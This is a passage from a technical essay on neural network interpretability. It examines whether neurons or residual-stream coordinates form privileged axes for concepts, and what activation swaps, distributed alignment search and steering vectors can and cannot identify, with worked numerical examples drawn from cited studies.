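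Oskin's explanation is that attention averages information from many tokens, and would blur neighbouring tokens' predictions if it used the directions that produce them. He tested this by turning the vectors that attention averages toward the unembedding's directions. A turn of 10 degrees did 64 times as much damage to the model's predictions as a random turn of the same size. When each token kept its own turned vector instead of an average, the ratio dropped to 1.05. For turns of 40 degrees with averaging, the ratio was 16, because turns that large cause damage in any direction. So a direction's relation to the vocabulary can matter a great deal even in a space with no special axes.

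The rest of the orientation seems to be free to vary. Oskin calls the axes in which the earlier layers hold concepts a "free gauge", meaning that the task does not determine them. He inserted a fixed rotation between the earlier and later layers, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He also chose a random set of axes before training and added a term to the training objective that rewarded the earlier layers for using them. The models adopted those axes, with no loss on the benchmarks. He trained them with a variant of Adam, so any bias it introduced toward the original axes was weak enough for the added term to override.

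This freedom differs from the exact symmetry of the rotated copy. The unembedding in Oskin's models has 50,257 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. These directions probably span the whole space, in which case any rotation would move at least one of them. Turning the earlier layers while the vocabulary stays fixed therefore requires different weights and generally produces a different function. Oskin's evidence shows only that training can find networks in many orientations that perform equally well.

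The performance measures may be too coarse to show whether those networks work equally well internally. When Oskin pushed every layer to write toward the vocabulary directions, the effective number of dimensions the earlier layers used fell from about 25 to 14, but the change did not show up in any of his three benchmarks. His averages also leave out runs that failed to train properly, including four of the nine runs of the ordinary models.

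## Whether individual neurons carry concepts better than rotated axes

The nonlinear function in an MLP fixes a set of axes, one for each neuron, but a network could still spread every concept over many neurons. To find out whether concepts line up with neurons, we have to compare the neurons with other axes for the same activations.

### The rotation test

1. Record a layer's activation vectors for many inputs, and label the inputs with the concepts of interest.
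2. Choose a score for how well the values along one axis match a concept, such as how accurately a threshold on that axis separates plural subjects from singular ones.
3. Score every neuron against every concept, and count the concepts for which at least one neuron reaches a fixed minimum score.
4. Multiply the activation vectors by a random rotation matrix and repeat step 3 on the new coordinates, with the same inputs, concepts, number of axes and minimum score.
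5. Try several more rotations to see how much the count varies by chance.

If the neurons score clearly higher than the rotated axes, concepts lie closer to neurons than they would by chance. If both score equally well, the layer may still represent the concepts, but its neurons are no more useful for finding them than any other set of axes. The rotation comes after the nonlinear function and loses no information, so a probe that reads the whole vector works equally well before and after it. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires scoring axes one at a time or a few at a time.

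High scores on neurons prove little without a comparison to rotated axes, because a search over many axes will find a good one by luck. Suppose plural sentences differ from singular ones by 16 units along a random direction in a layer of 256 neurons, and each neuron also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A typical neuron then shifts by about one standard deviation between singular and plural, but the neuron closest to the concept's direction shifts by about three. A threshold on that neuron would sort about 93% of sentences correctly. It would look like a "plural neuron" even though the concept's direction was random, and any random rotation of the layer would contain an axis about as good.

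### Two early results on image networks

Researchers used to explain a unit in an image network by collecting the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions. They compared the images with the highest values of one coordinate of φ(x), the activation vector for image x, with those with the highest values of φ(x) · v, where v is a random direction. They did this for a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, an image classifier, using images that were not in the training data.

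Single units and random directions both gave sets of images with something in common. With images of digits, one unit seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the whole space of activations holds the meaning, rather than the individual units. But they judged the images by eye and gave no scores comparing how consistent the two kinds of direction were.

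Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled images with labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and most of these labels mark individual pixels. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same filter all over the image, so it produces a map of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues kept the locations where its activation was in the top 0.5% over the whole dataset, then compared the resulting region with the labels for each concept:

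overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector. This threshold is low, since two equally large regions need to share only about 8% of each region's pixels to reach it. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

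Randomly rotating the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. Rotating only partway toward the random axes reduced it by less. The next layer could undo the rotation, so this loss of interpretability is unrelated to how well the network performs.

The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in the count in both networks it tested. It also found that, for most concepts, the best unit was a better match than the best rotated axis. The count alone could not show this because it records each concept only once. It would have dropped if many rotated axes had detected the same few concepts, even if each axis had matched its concept well.

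The different measures can explain most of the apparent conflict. In the later layers of a trained network, similar images have similar activation vectors, so the images that lie farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so this resemblance remains. The images that Szegedy and colleagues collected therefore show that the layer groups similar images together, but they provide little evidence about its axes.

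Bau and colleagues looked at a much larger share of the activations, where mixing has more effect. Suppose 20 neurons each respond only to their own concept, each concept covers 100 locations, and we keep the 100 strongest locations for every axis. Each neuron then has an overlap score of 1. An axis that mixes all 20 neurons equally keeps about five locations from each concept, so its score for each concept is 5/195, or 0.026, which is too low for the axis to count as a detector. Its ten most activating images could still all show dogs if dogs produced the largest values.

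A fixed list of concepts could also put rotated axes at a disadvantage if it mainly left out consistent patterns that they detect. But the same list applies to the neurons, and it is hard to see why the omissions would favor them. Human raters gave the automatic labels some support. Among the 194 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

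The evidence from AlexNet therefore favours Bau and colleagues, because the network's neurons match familiar concepts better than random axes do. But a neuron may still have more than one meaning, and some other set of axes might match concepts better than the neurons do.

### Whether selective neurons matter to the network

A neuron can match a concept well and still contribute little to the network's answers. Researchers have studied this mainly through class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one class of images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, define it as

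selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared each unit's selectivity with the damage done by removing that unit alone. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two had a rank correlation of −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

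Other experiments reviewed by Leavitt and Morcos gave different results. Amjad and colleagues (2018) got a similar result for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed many units together. Several units may do the same job, so removing one makes little difference. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the unit responded to most. Gains on other classes often kept overall accuracy about the same. Results for language are also mixed. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) did more damage by removing units selective for linguistic features than by removing others, but Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) got unclear results when they removed a well-known "sentiment neuron".

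Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need to learn selective units by changing the training objective, because removing a unit from a trained network can't show this. They added a term that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of all units except those in the output layer, which has to be selective, and trained 20 copies of the network for each setting. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images. On CIFAR-10, reducing another network's selectivity by a factor of 2.5 didn't affect its accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network and dataset they tried.

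The penalty applies only to individual units, so a network could have avoided it by rotating its selective directions away from the axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by looking for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also seemed less selective than those in ordinary networks, so the penalized networks had learned to classify images with less selectivity overall, rather than just moving the same selective features to other axes.

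This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly class-selective neurons, but weaker evidence about concepts, because classes are only one kind of concept. For example, a unit whose activation averages 6 in each of five image classes that contain grass and 0 in five other classes has a selectivity of about 0.38, even though it responds only to grass. A network that can do without selective units may also still use them when training doesn't discourage them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand a network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that units can still show which visual concepts a scene classifier relies on, but accepts that its method depends on interpretable units emerging in training.

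### Neurons against learned directions

Random rotations are a weak baseline because they aren't chosen to be interpretable. A harder test is to compare neurons with the directions found by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In three online experiments, 481 participants saw the images that most activated a neuron or a learned direction. The neuron or direction counted as interpretable if participants could recognise a common pattern in those images and find it again in new ones. This is close to the method of Szegedy and colleagues, but it also requires the pattern to hold in new images.

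The learned directions were consistently easier to understand than the neurons, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 appeared more interpretable than VGG16 only when Colin and colleagues used learned directions. They attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50.

These results are compatible with Network Dissection, since neurons can match concepts better than random axes but worse than directions found by a search algorithm. A test of the neurons' axes in particular would have to give them and the alternative axes the same search effort, so this comparison isn't a rotation test. The experiments also measure what people recognise in images, rather than which directions the network uses to classify them.

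### Sparse circuits in language models

Neurons do better when the goal is to explain a language model's behaviour with as few components as possible. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. They looked for a circuit, here meaning a small set of components that can do the task when all the others are held at their average activations. The sentences followed four templates, from simple ones such as "The parents are" to ones with a second noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each template, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

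Let D be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. The two measures are

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

completeness = (D_rest − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D_full is the value of D in the normal model, and D_none is its value when every component is set to its average. D_circuit is the value when only the circuit keeps its own activations, and D_rest is the value when only the components outside the circuit keep theirs. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If D is 4 in the full model, 0 with every component averaged, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 with the rest alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

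Testing every possible set of neurons would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect and added the neurons with the largest estimates to the circuit first. The estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of D, which measures how sensitive D is to that neuron. They used integrated gradients, a common method that averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. They also used RelP, which takes one gradient from a copy of the model with its nonlinear operations frozen into fixed multipliers. They always tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

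When neurons were selected with RelP, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That total counts a neuron separately at each token position, and Llama has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons per position. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the autoencoder ones, so part of the autoencoders' apparent advantage came from the selection method. Neurons were also competitive with autoencoder features in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

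Earlier studies often represented neurons by the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which are coordinates along the axes of the residual stream. Circuits built from the actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that the MLP's nonlinear function makes the neurons' axes special.

That is a plausible explanation, but the comparison changes more than the axes. Each layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. The output coordinates with the largest estimated effects are also concentrated in the last two layers, while the important neurons are spread more evenly through the model. A cleaner control would be to rotate the neurons' activations after the nonlinear function, put the inverse rotation into the next matrix, and search for a circuit again. Arora and colleagues compare neurons with several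 other kinds of component, but not with rotated neurons.

Such a control would measure how many more axes it takes to account for the same effect after a rotation. Suppose the activations of two neurons change by (4, 0) between the singular and plural sentence, and the gradient is (1, 0). Multiplying these coordinate by coordinate gives estimated effects of 4 and 0, so one neuron is enough. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the change is (2.83, −2.83) and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71), which gives effects of 2 and 2. The total is still 4, but both axes are now needed to account for it. Rotated neurons would probably need much larger circuits, because only a few of the original neurons carry most of the effect, but the size of the difference is unknown.

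Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that each neuron in it holds one concept. The method selects neurons for their effect on one verb choice, and the same neurons may do other things in other sentences. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, so it is close to a neuron for "plural". A neuron in layer 30 takes positive values at the end of English phrases joined by "and", and negative values on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. A third neuron, according to its automatic description, takes positive values on the word "Times" and negative values on words that introduce lists. All three help the model choose the verb, but the second and third are not reliable indicators of a plural.

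Single neurons can nevertheless have a strong and understandable effect. The researchers asked a chat version of the same model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question they found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 questions. This shows that the neuron matters for the task, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because they were easy to describe, so we learn little from them about the other 234.

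The agreement tests use short, regular sentences, and even a circuit of a few hundred neurons is too large for a person to interpret easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that researchers should try the neurons before training another set of directions, and the results support that advice, at least for agreement.

### Reading concepts from the signs of single coordinates

A similar claim about the residual stream needs more support, because no nonlinear function acts directly on its coordinates. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla argues that each coordinate's sign carries meaning and its size carries confidence, so researchers can read concepts without learning new directions.

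The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records the sign of each coordinate at one layer. For a category such as animals, it takes 50 example tokens and keeps the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores any other token by the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign. Nalagatla tested 175 categories in four language models and measured AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random token outside it. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 0.993, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the best single coordinate.

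These are high scores, but signs can separate categories in almost any basis. If the angle between two vectors is θ, their signs along a randomly chosen axis agree with probability

P(same sign) = 1 − θ/π

Two vectors separated by an angle θ have different signs on a random axis only when the boundary perpendicular to that axis passes between them, which happens for a fraction θ/π of random axes. Suppose the vectors for two animal words are 60 degrees apart, and those for an animal word and an unrelated word are 90 degrees apart. With 2,560 random axes, the two animal words will agree on about 1,707 signs and the unrelated pair on about 1,280. Chance changes these counts by only about 25, so counting matching signs would easily distinguish the pairs. This would work because animal words have similar vectors, even if no coordinate had anything to do with animals.

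The same applies to the prediction test, in which Nalagatla replaced every coordinate in the final vector with 1 or -1, according to its sign. The expected next token stayed among the top five in 60% to 93% of prompts, depending on the model. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, as they roughly do after a random rotation, the cosine of the angle between the vector and its signs is about 0.80. A few very large entries lower the cosine. It is about 0.71 for a vector with one entry of 20 and 1,279 bell-curve entries of typical size 1. Signs could therefore preserve at least as much of the vector in a rotated basis as in the original one, although an accurate prediction depends on more than this angle.

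Nalagatla also trained linear probes on the same categories. The probes improved the average AUC by only 0.018, and the signs of their weights matched those found by the simpler method 99.9% of the time on the most informative coordinates. Nalagatla interprets this as evidence that the probes learned to use the original axes. But a linear probe often points roughly from the average of the other tokens to the average of the category. Its weight on each coordinate then has the same sign as the difference between the averages, whichever axes we choose. A weighted vote over hundreds of coordinates is a direction in the residual stream, and these results don't show that this direction is especially aligned with the original axes.

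The causal experiments have the same problem. Flipping the signs in a category's pattern near the end of the model usually lowered the scores of its words by 5 to 24 points, while flipping an equal number of random coordinates lowered them by at most about 4 points. The effect appeared only when Nalagatla flipped more than about 200 to 500 coordinates. Many coordinates together therefore affect the concept, but a similar edit in rotated axes might too. Nalagatla also forced the same coordinates to their expected signs as a control, and this had little effect. Most of them already had those signs, so the control changed the vector much less than the flips did and can't show that sign matters more than size.

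The paper's other controls include random example tokens, untrained models and shuffled weights. They provide good evidence that the categories are real and that training produced them. None compares the original coordinates with a rotated basis, which would test whether the original axes carry concepts better. Nalagatla claims that the standard basis is good enough for reading features, which the results support, and explicitly does not claim that it is unique or optimal.

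The missing test would be easy to run, since it only requires multiplying the stored vectors by a random rotation and repeating the search with the same examples and thresholds. The combined scores would probably change little. The AUC of the best single coordinate would be more informative, because a drop well below 0.77 to 0.84 after rotation would be evidence that categories lie closer to the original coordinates than to random axes.

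## What interventions on activations can and cannot identify

Changing a network's activations gives stronger evidence than a probe does about what information the network uses, but most of these experiments act on a whole subspace, which has no preferred axes.

### Swapping a subspace between two sentences

Take "The key to the cabinet" as the base sentence and "The keys to the cabinet" as the donor. Let h_base and h_donor be their activation vectors at the same layer and token position, and let the columns of a matrix U be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace under test. The swap is

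h_new = h_base + UUᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

Multiplying by Uᵀ measures how far the two vectors differ along each direction, and multiplying by U turns these measurements back into a vector. Adding this vector to the base gives an activation that matches the donor inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. If the model now assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", something in the subspace can control the verb.

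Replacing U with UQ, where Q rotates or reflects the axes within the subspace, doesn't change the projection UUᵀ. h_new and everything the model computes from it therefore stay the same, so neither more data nor a finer measure of the output can distinguish the two sets of axes.

For example, let h_base be (1, 2, 5) and h_donor be (4, 0, 7). Replacing the first two coordinates of h_base with those of h_donor gives (4, 0, 5). If we instead rotate the axes of that plane by 45 degrees, the difference h_donor − h_base = (3, −2, 2) has components of about 0.71 along (0.71, 0.71, 0) and 3.54 along (0.71, −0.71, 0). Adding both components to h_base, each along its own axis, gives (4, 0, 5) again.

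The result of swapping one axis at a time depends on the choice of axes. Swapping along the first original axis gives (4, 2, 5), while swapping along the first rotated axis gives (1.5, 2.5, 5). But each swap shows only the effect of changing the activation along one line. To argue that two axes are special, one would have to show that they divide the contents of the plane in a way that other pairs don't.

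### Letting training choose the subspace

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns U so that researchers don't have to guess it.

1. Write down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, such as "find the subject's number, then pick the matching verb".
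2. For each base and donor, work out what the algorithm would answer if one of its variables, such as the number, took its value from the donor.
3. Swap the current subspace in the network and compare the output with that answer.
4. Adjust U to reduce the error, keep the network's own weights fixed, and repeat from step 2.
5. Test the final U on new pairs. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange accuracy.

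The original method learned a rotation of the whole activation vector and swapped the first few rotated coordinates. *RAVEL* (2024) describes a version that requires less computation because it learns only the directions to swap, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes one that also learns how many directions to swap. When the algorithm has one variable, the training error depends on U only through UUᵀ, so training does not favor any particular set of axes within the subspace. Two runs could find the same subspace with completely different columns of U, so there is no basis for interpreting the first column as a component of the concept.

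An algorithm with two variables can narrow down the axes, because each variable needs its own subspace. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only when both are 1. The network rotates the input vector by 20 degrees and outputs "true" if the two resulting hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first hidden value from the second run into the first gives (0.60, 0.94). These add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The same swap in the algorithm changes the first input to 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". If we undo the rotation before swapping and restore it afterwards, each swapped coordinate equals one input, and the network's output matches the algorithm's for every swap.

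Even here, the swaps determine the two lines only approximately. If we turn both lines by 3 degrees in either direction, every swap of one variable still gives the right answer, because the output shows only whether the sum exceeds 1.8.

Perfect interchange accuracy can also be misleading about what a subspace stores. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They found a subspace with 100% interchange accuracy for the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". On closer analysis, this subspace split into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the model seemed to store the two words there rather than their relation. In a second network, which compared pairs of items for equality, the subspaces for "these two are equal" did not split this way.

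### Random directions as a control

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models separate fact from fiction. They gave models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They then looked for a learned subspace that controls which colour the model reports, and call it a router because it selects the context the model takes the colour from.

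In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping activations along a random direction produced the donor context's colour in 58% of held-out cases, the same rate as swapping along the difference between the two contexts' average activations. One direction learned with DAS reached 88%, two reached 97%, and four reached 100%. The evidence for the learned subspace is the gain over 58%, since a random direction does that well.

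A single random direction could have been a badly misleading control. In a related test, Steele and colleagues added a vector to the activations instead of swapping a subspace. Their hand-built vector changed the colour in 48% of cases. Twenty random vectors of the same length, tuned in the same way, changed it in 16% to 58% of cases, so the hand-built vector was no better than chance.

The researchers then learned an eight-dimensional subspace from one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and past events. They scored the results as

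transfer index = (cross-type − random) / (within-type − random)

where each term is the share of cases in which the swap changed the colour. For example, a cross-type rate of 0.83, a random rate of 0.37 and a within-type rate of 1 give an index of 0.73. The three models averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. Steele and colleagues had set 0.7 in advance as the bar for calling the mechanism shared, and individual runs of two of the models fell below it.

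This is good evidence that several kinds of context depend on overlapping subspaces, but it doesn't identify the axes inside them or even how many dimensions they have. Swapping 4, 8 or 16 learned directions gave 100% control in Qwen each time, and transfer with four directions was within 0.06 of transfer with eight. Random subspaces are also a weak baseline, since they rarely contain much of any direction that matters. Comparing several independently trained subspaces would better test whether training always finds the same one.

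The result also depends on which output DAS is trained to change. In another experiment, Qwen had to report an object's colour or say who should receive it under a rule that gave blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the recipient. The subspace trained to change the recipient also did so every time, and it changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. A description of a subspace as "the subspace for colour" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which use of the colour the subspace controls.

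Steele and colleagues also cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who warn that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any nonlinear map. DAS avoids this problem because its map is linear, but a linear subspace can still pass the test for the wrong reason.

### Whether the network normally uses the subspace

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network in which a swap works by a route that the network never uses. It turns a number x into three hidden values and computes its output from them:

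h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5. Swapping only h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. But swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as swapping h₃. This happens because the swap adds part of the difference in the disconnected h₁ to the dormant h₂, giving h₂ a value it never takes in a normal run.

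Let a = (1, 0, 1) be the direction in which the hidden vector changes with x, and let b = (0, 2, 1) be the weights that produce the output. Swapping along a unit vector v changes the output by (v · a)(v · b) times the difference between the two inputs, so the swap succeeds completely for every unit vector v with (v · a)(v · b) = 1.

| Direction v | v · a | v · b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third hidden value, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
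| Disconnected plus dormant, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Line along which the data vary, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Line that the output reads, (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 1 |

Infinitely many other directions meet this condition. Makelov and colleagues point out that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the second direction in the table takes over the role of the first. Their distinction between signal, disconnected and dormant parts therefore assumes that the three original coordinates are the right units, although nothing in this linear example makes them special. They argue that in a real transformer, a rotation that removed the problem would mix the activations of components that do different jobs, such as MLP layers and attention heads.

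Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write which name position to avoid into the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads and appeared to contribute little. They nevertheless used DAS to look for a direction carrying the signal in the MLP's neurons, and compared it with a direction learned in the residual stream.

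Each swap's effect is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| Swapped part | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
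| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, the set of vectors it turns into zero. If the rest of the learned direction carries the signal, removing the part in the null space should make no difference, but in the MLP this removal eliminated most of the intervention's effect.

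The strongest evidence that the MLP direction is misleading is that the researchers still found a direction in the MLP's neurons, with an even larger effect, after replacing its weights with random matrices. A successful swap in this layer therefore can't show that the layer learned anything about names. Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend searching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it.

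### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction usually has a part in the null space. Removing that part can weaken a good direction as well.

They show this with (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries the signal in the tiny network. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Using only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that both sides accept.

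This result depends on using the piece at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that the piece spans, which is equivalent to scaling it to length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but with rescaling the output reaches 5 and the good direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the output depends only on activity along one line, and the remaining piece of either direction lies on that line. Without rescaling, both directions fail. The test can't distinguish them in this example either way, so part of the objection still holds. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 dimensions of neuron activity rather than one.

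Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to interpret, since the swap changed only 4.2% of predictions. They note that a swap can halve the model's preference without changing its behaviour, for example by reducing the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2's odds in this task are typically about 33 to 1 for the right name, and reducing its preference by 46.7% would lower them to about 6.5 to 1. A component that shifts the odds this much is worth explaining, even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

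Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment is more convincing. To change a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one particular answer. This objection doesn't apply to the names experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

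The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment and got an interchange accuracy of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Both results are reasons to look for the signal in the residual stream, but they don't determine a unique direction there. Makelov and colleagues found a second good direction by calculating which change would most affect the copying heads' attention. It was about 39 degrees from the one DAS learned, and swapping along it flipped 45% of predictions.

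### Removing one direction and finding another

Swaps can also miss a concept that the network uses, because other components carry the same signal or because several components carry it jointly. When Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads of layer 8 one at a time, each gave an interchange accuracy of 0%. The two most important heads together reached less than 20%, and the combined output of all the layer's heads reached about 48%.

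Iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues developed in 2020, looks for redundancy in what a probe can read. One trains a linear probe for the concept and removes its direction w, scaled to length one, from every activation vector:

h → h − (w · h)w

One then trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. If the second probe does better than chance, the concept could be read from more than one direction.

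Suppose making a word plural adds 2 to each of two coordinates, which also vary randomly with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The best probe relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate, pointing along (0.24, 0.97), and is right about 99% of the time. After we remove that direction, a new probe is still right about 77% of the time, because the first probe didn't point along the line between the singular and plural averages. Removing the direction of that line, (0.71, 0.71), would have reduced any linear probe to chance.

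The number of rounds is therefore not the number of copies of the concept the network stores. It also doesn't show that later layers use any of the removed directions. Establishing redundancy in the computation requires removing a direction and testing whether the behaviour persists, as Schiffman did in the networks trained on modular addition.

### Steering vectors that seem interchangeable

Steering means adding a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often calculate v by subtracting the average activation for one kind of prompt from the average for its opposite, such as informal from formal. If the text becomes more formal, this shows that adding v can increase formality, but it does not establish that v is the model's direction for formality.

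Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many other vectors would work equally well. For small changes, steering alters the model's scores for the next token by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the scores. If J has a null space and z lies in it, then Jz = 0 and

J(v + z) = Jv + Jz = Jv

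The vectors v and v + z then have the same effect, even though they point in different directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering halfway through each model. They studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and calculated each vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Separate classifiers scored the models' output. They compared steering vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread, and treated two vectors' effects as equivalent when d was between −0.2 and 0.2.

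The main test added a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Over ten random vectors and 100 new prompts, the average difference from ordinary steering was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In a test of 50 random directions, the average was below 0.2 for seven of the ten combinations of model and trait, and between 0.24 and 0.29 for the other three.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations for the same prompts vary most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their scores never differed by more than about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the scores differed by only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that successful steering doesn't show which direction represents a trait.

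### How much of a steering vector remains undetermined

The conclusion is a reasonable warning, but part of the vector can still be identified. Split v into z, which lies in the null space of J, and r, which is perpendicular to it. If v and v′ have the same effect, then J(v − v′) = 0, so they can differ only in z and must share the same r. For example, if J measures only the component along (0.6, 0.8), then (3, 4) and (6.2, 1.6) both give a reading of 5. They point in different directions, but r is (3, 4) for both. Under the linear approximation, the part of a steering vector that produces a given effect on the output for a given prompt is therefore unique.

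The harmless part also depends on the prompt, because J does. Suppose the scores depend only on the first coordinate for one prompt and only on the second for another. Adding (0, 1) to v then changes the scores for the second prompt but not the first, and only the zero vector can be added without changing the scores for either. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same output for every prompt and every steering strength. Their proof assumes that all prompts share one null space, but different prompts can have different null spaces.

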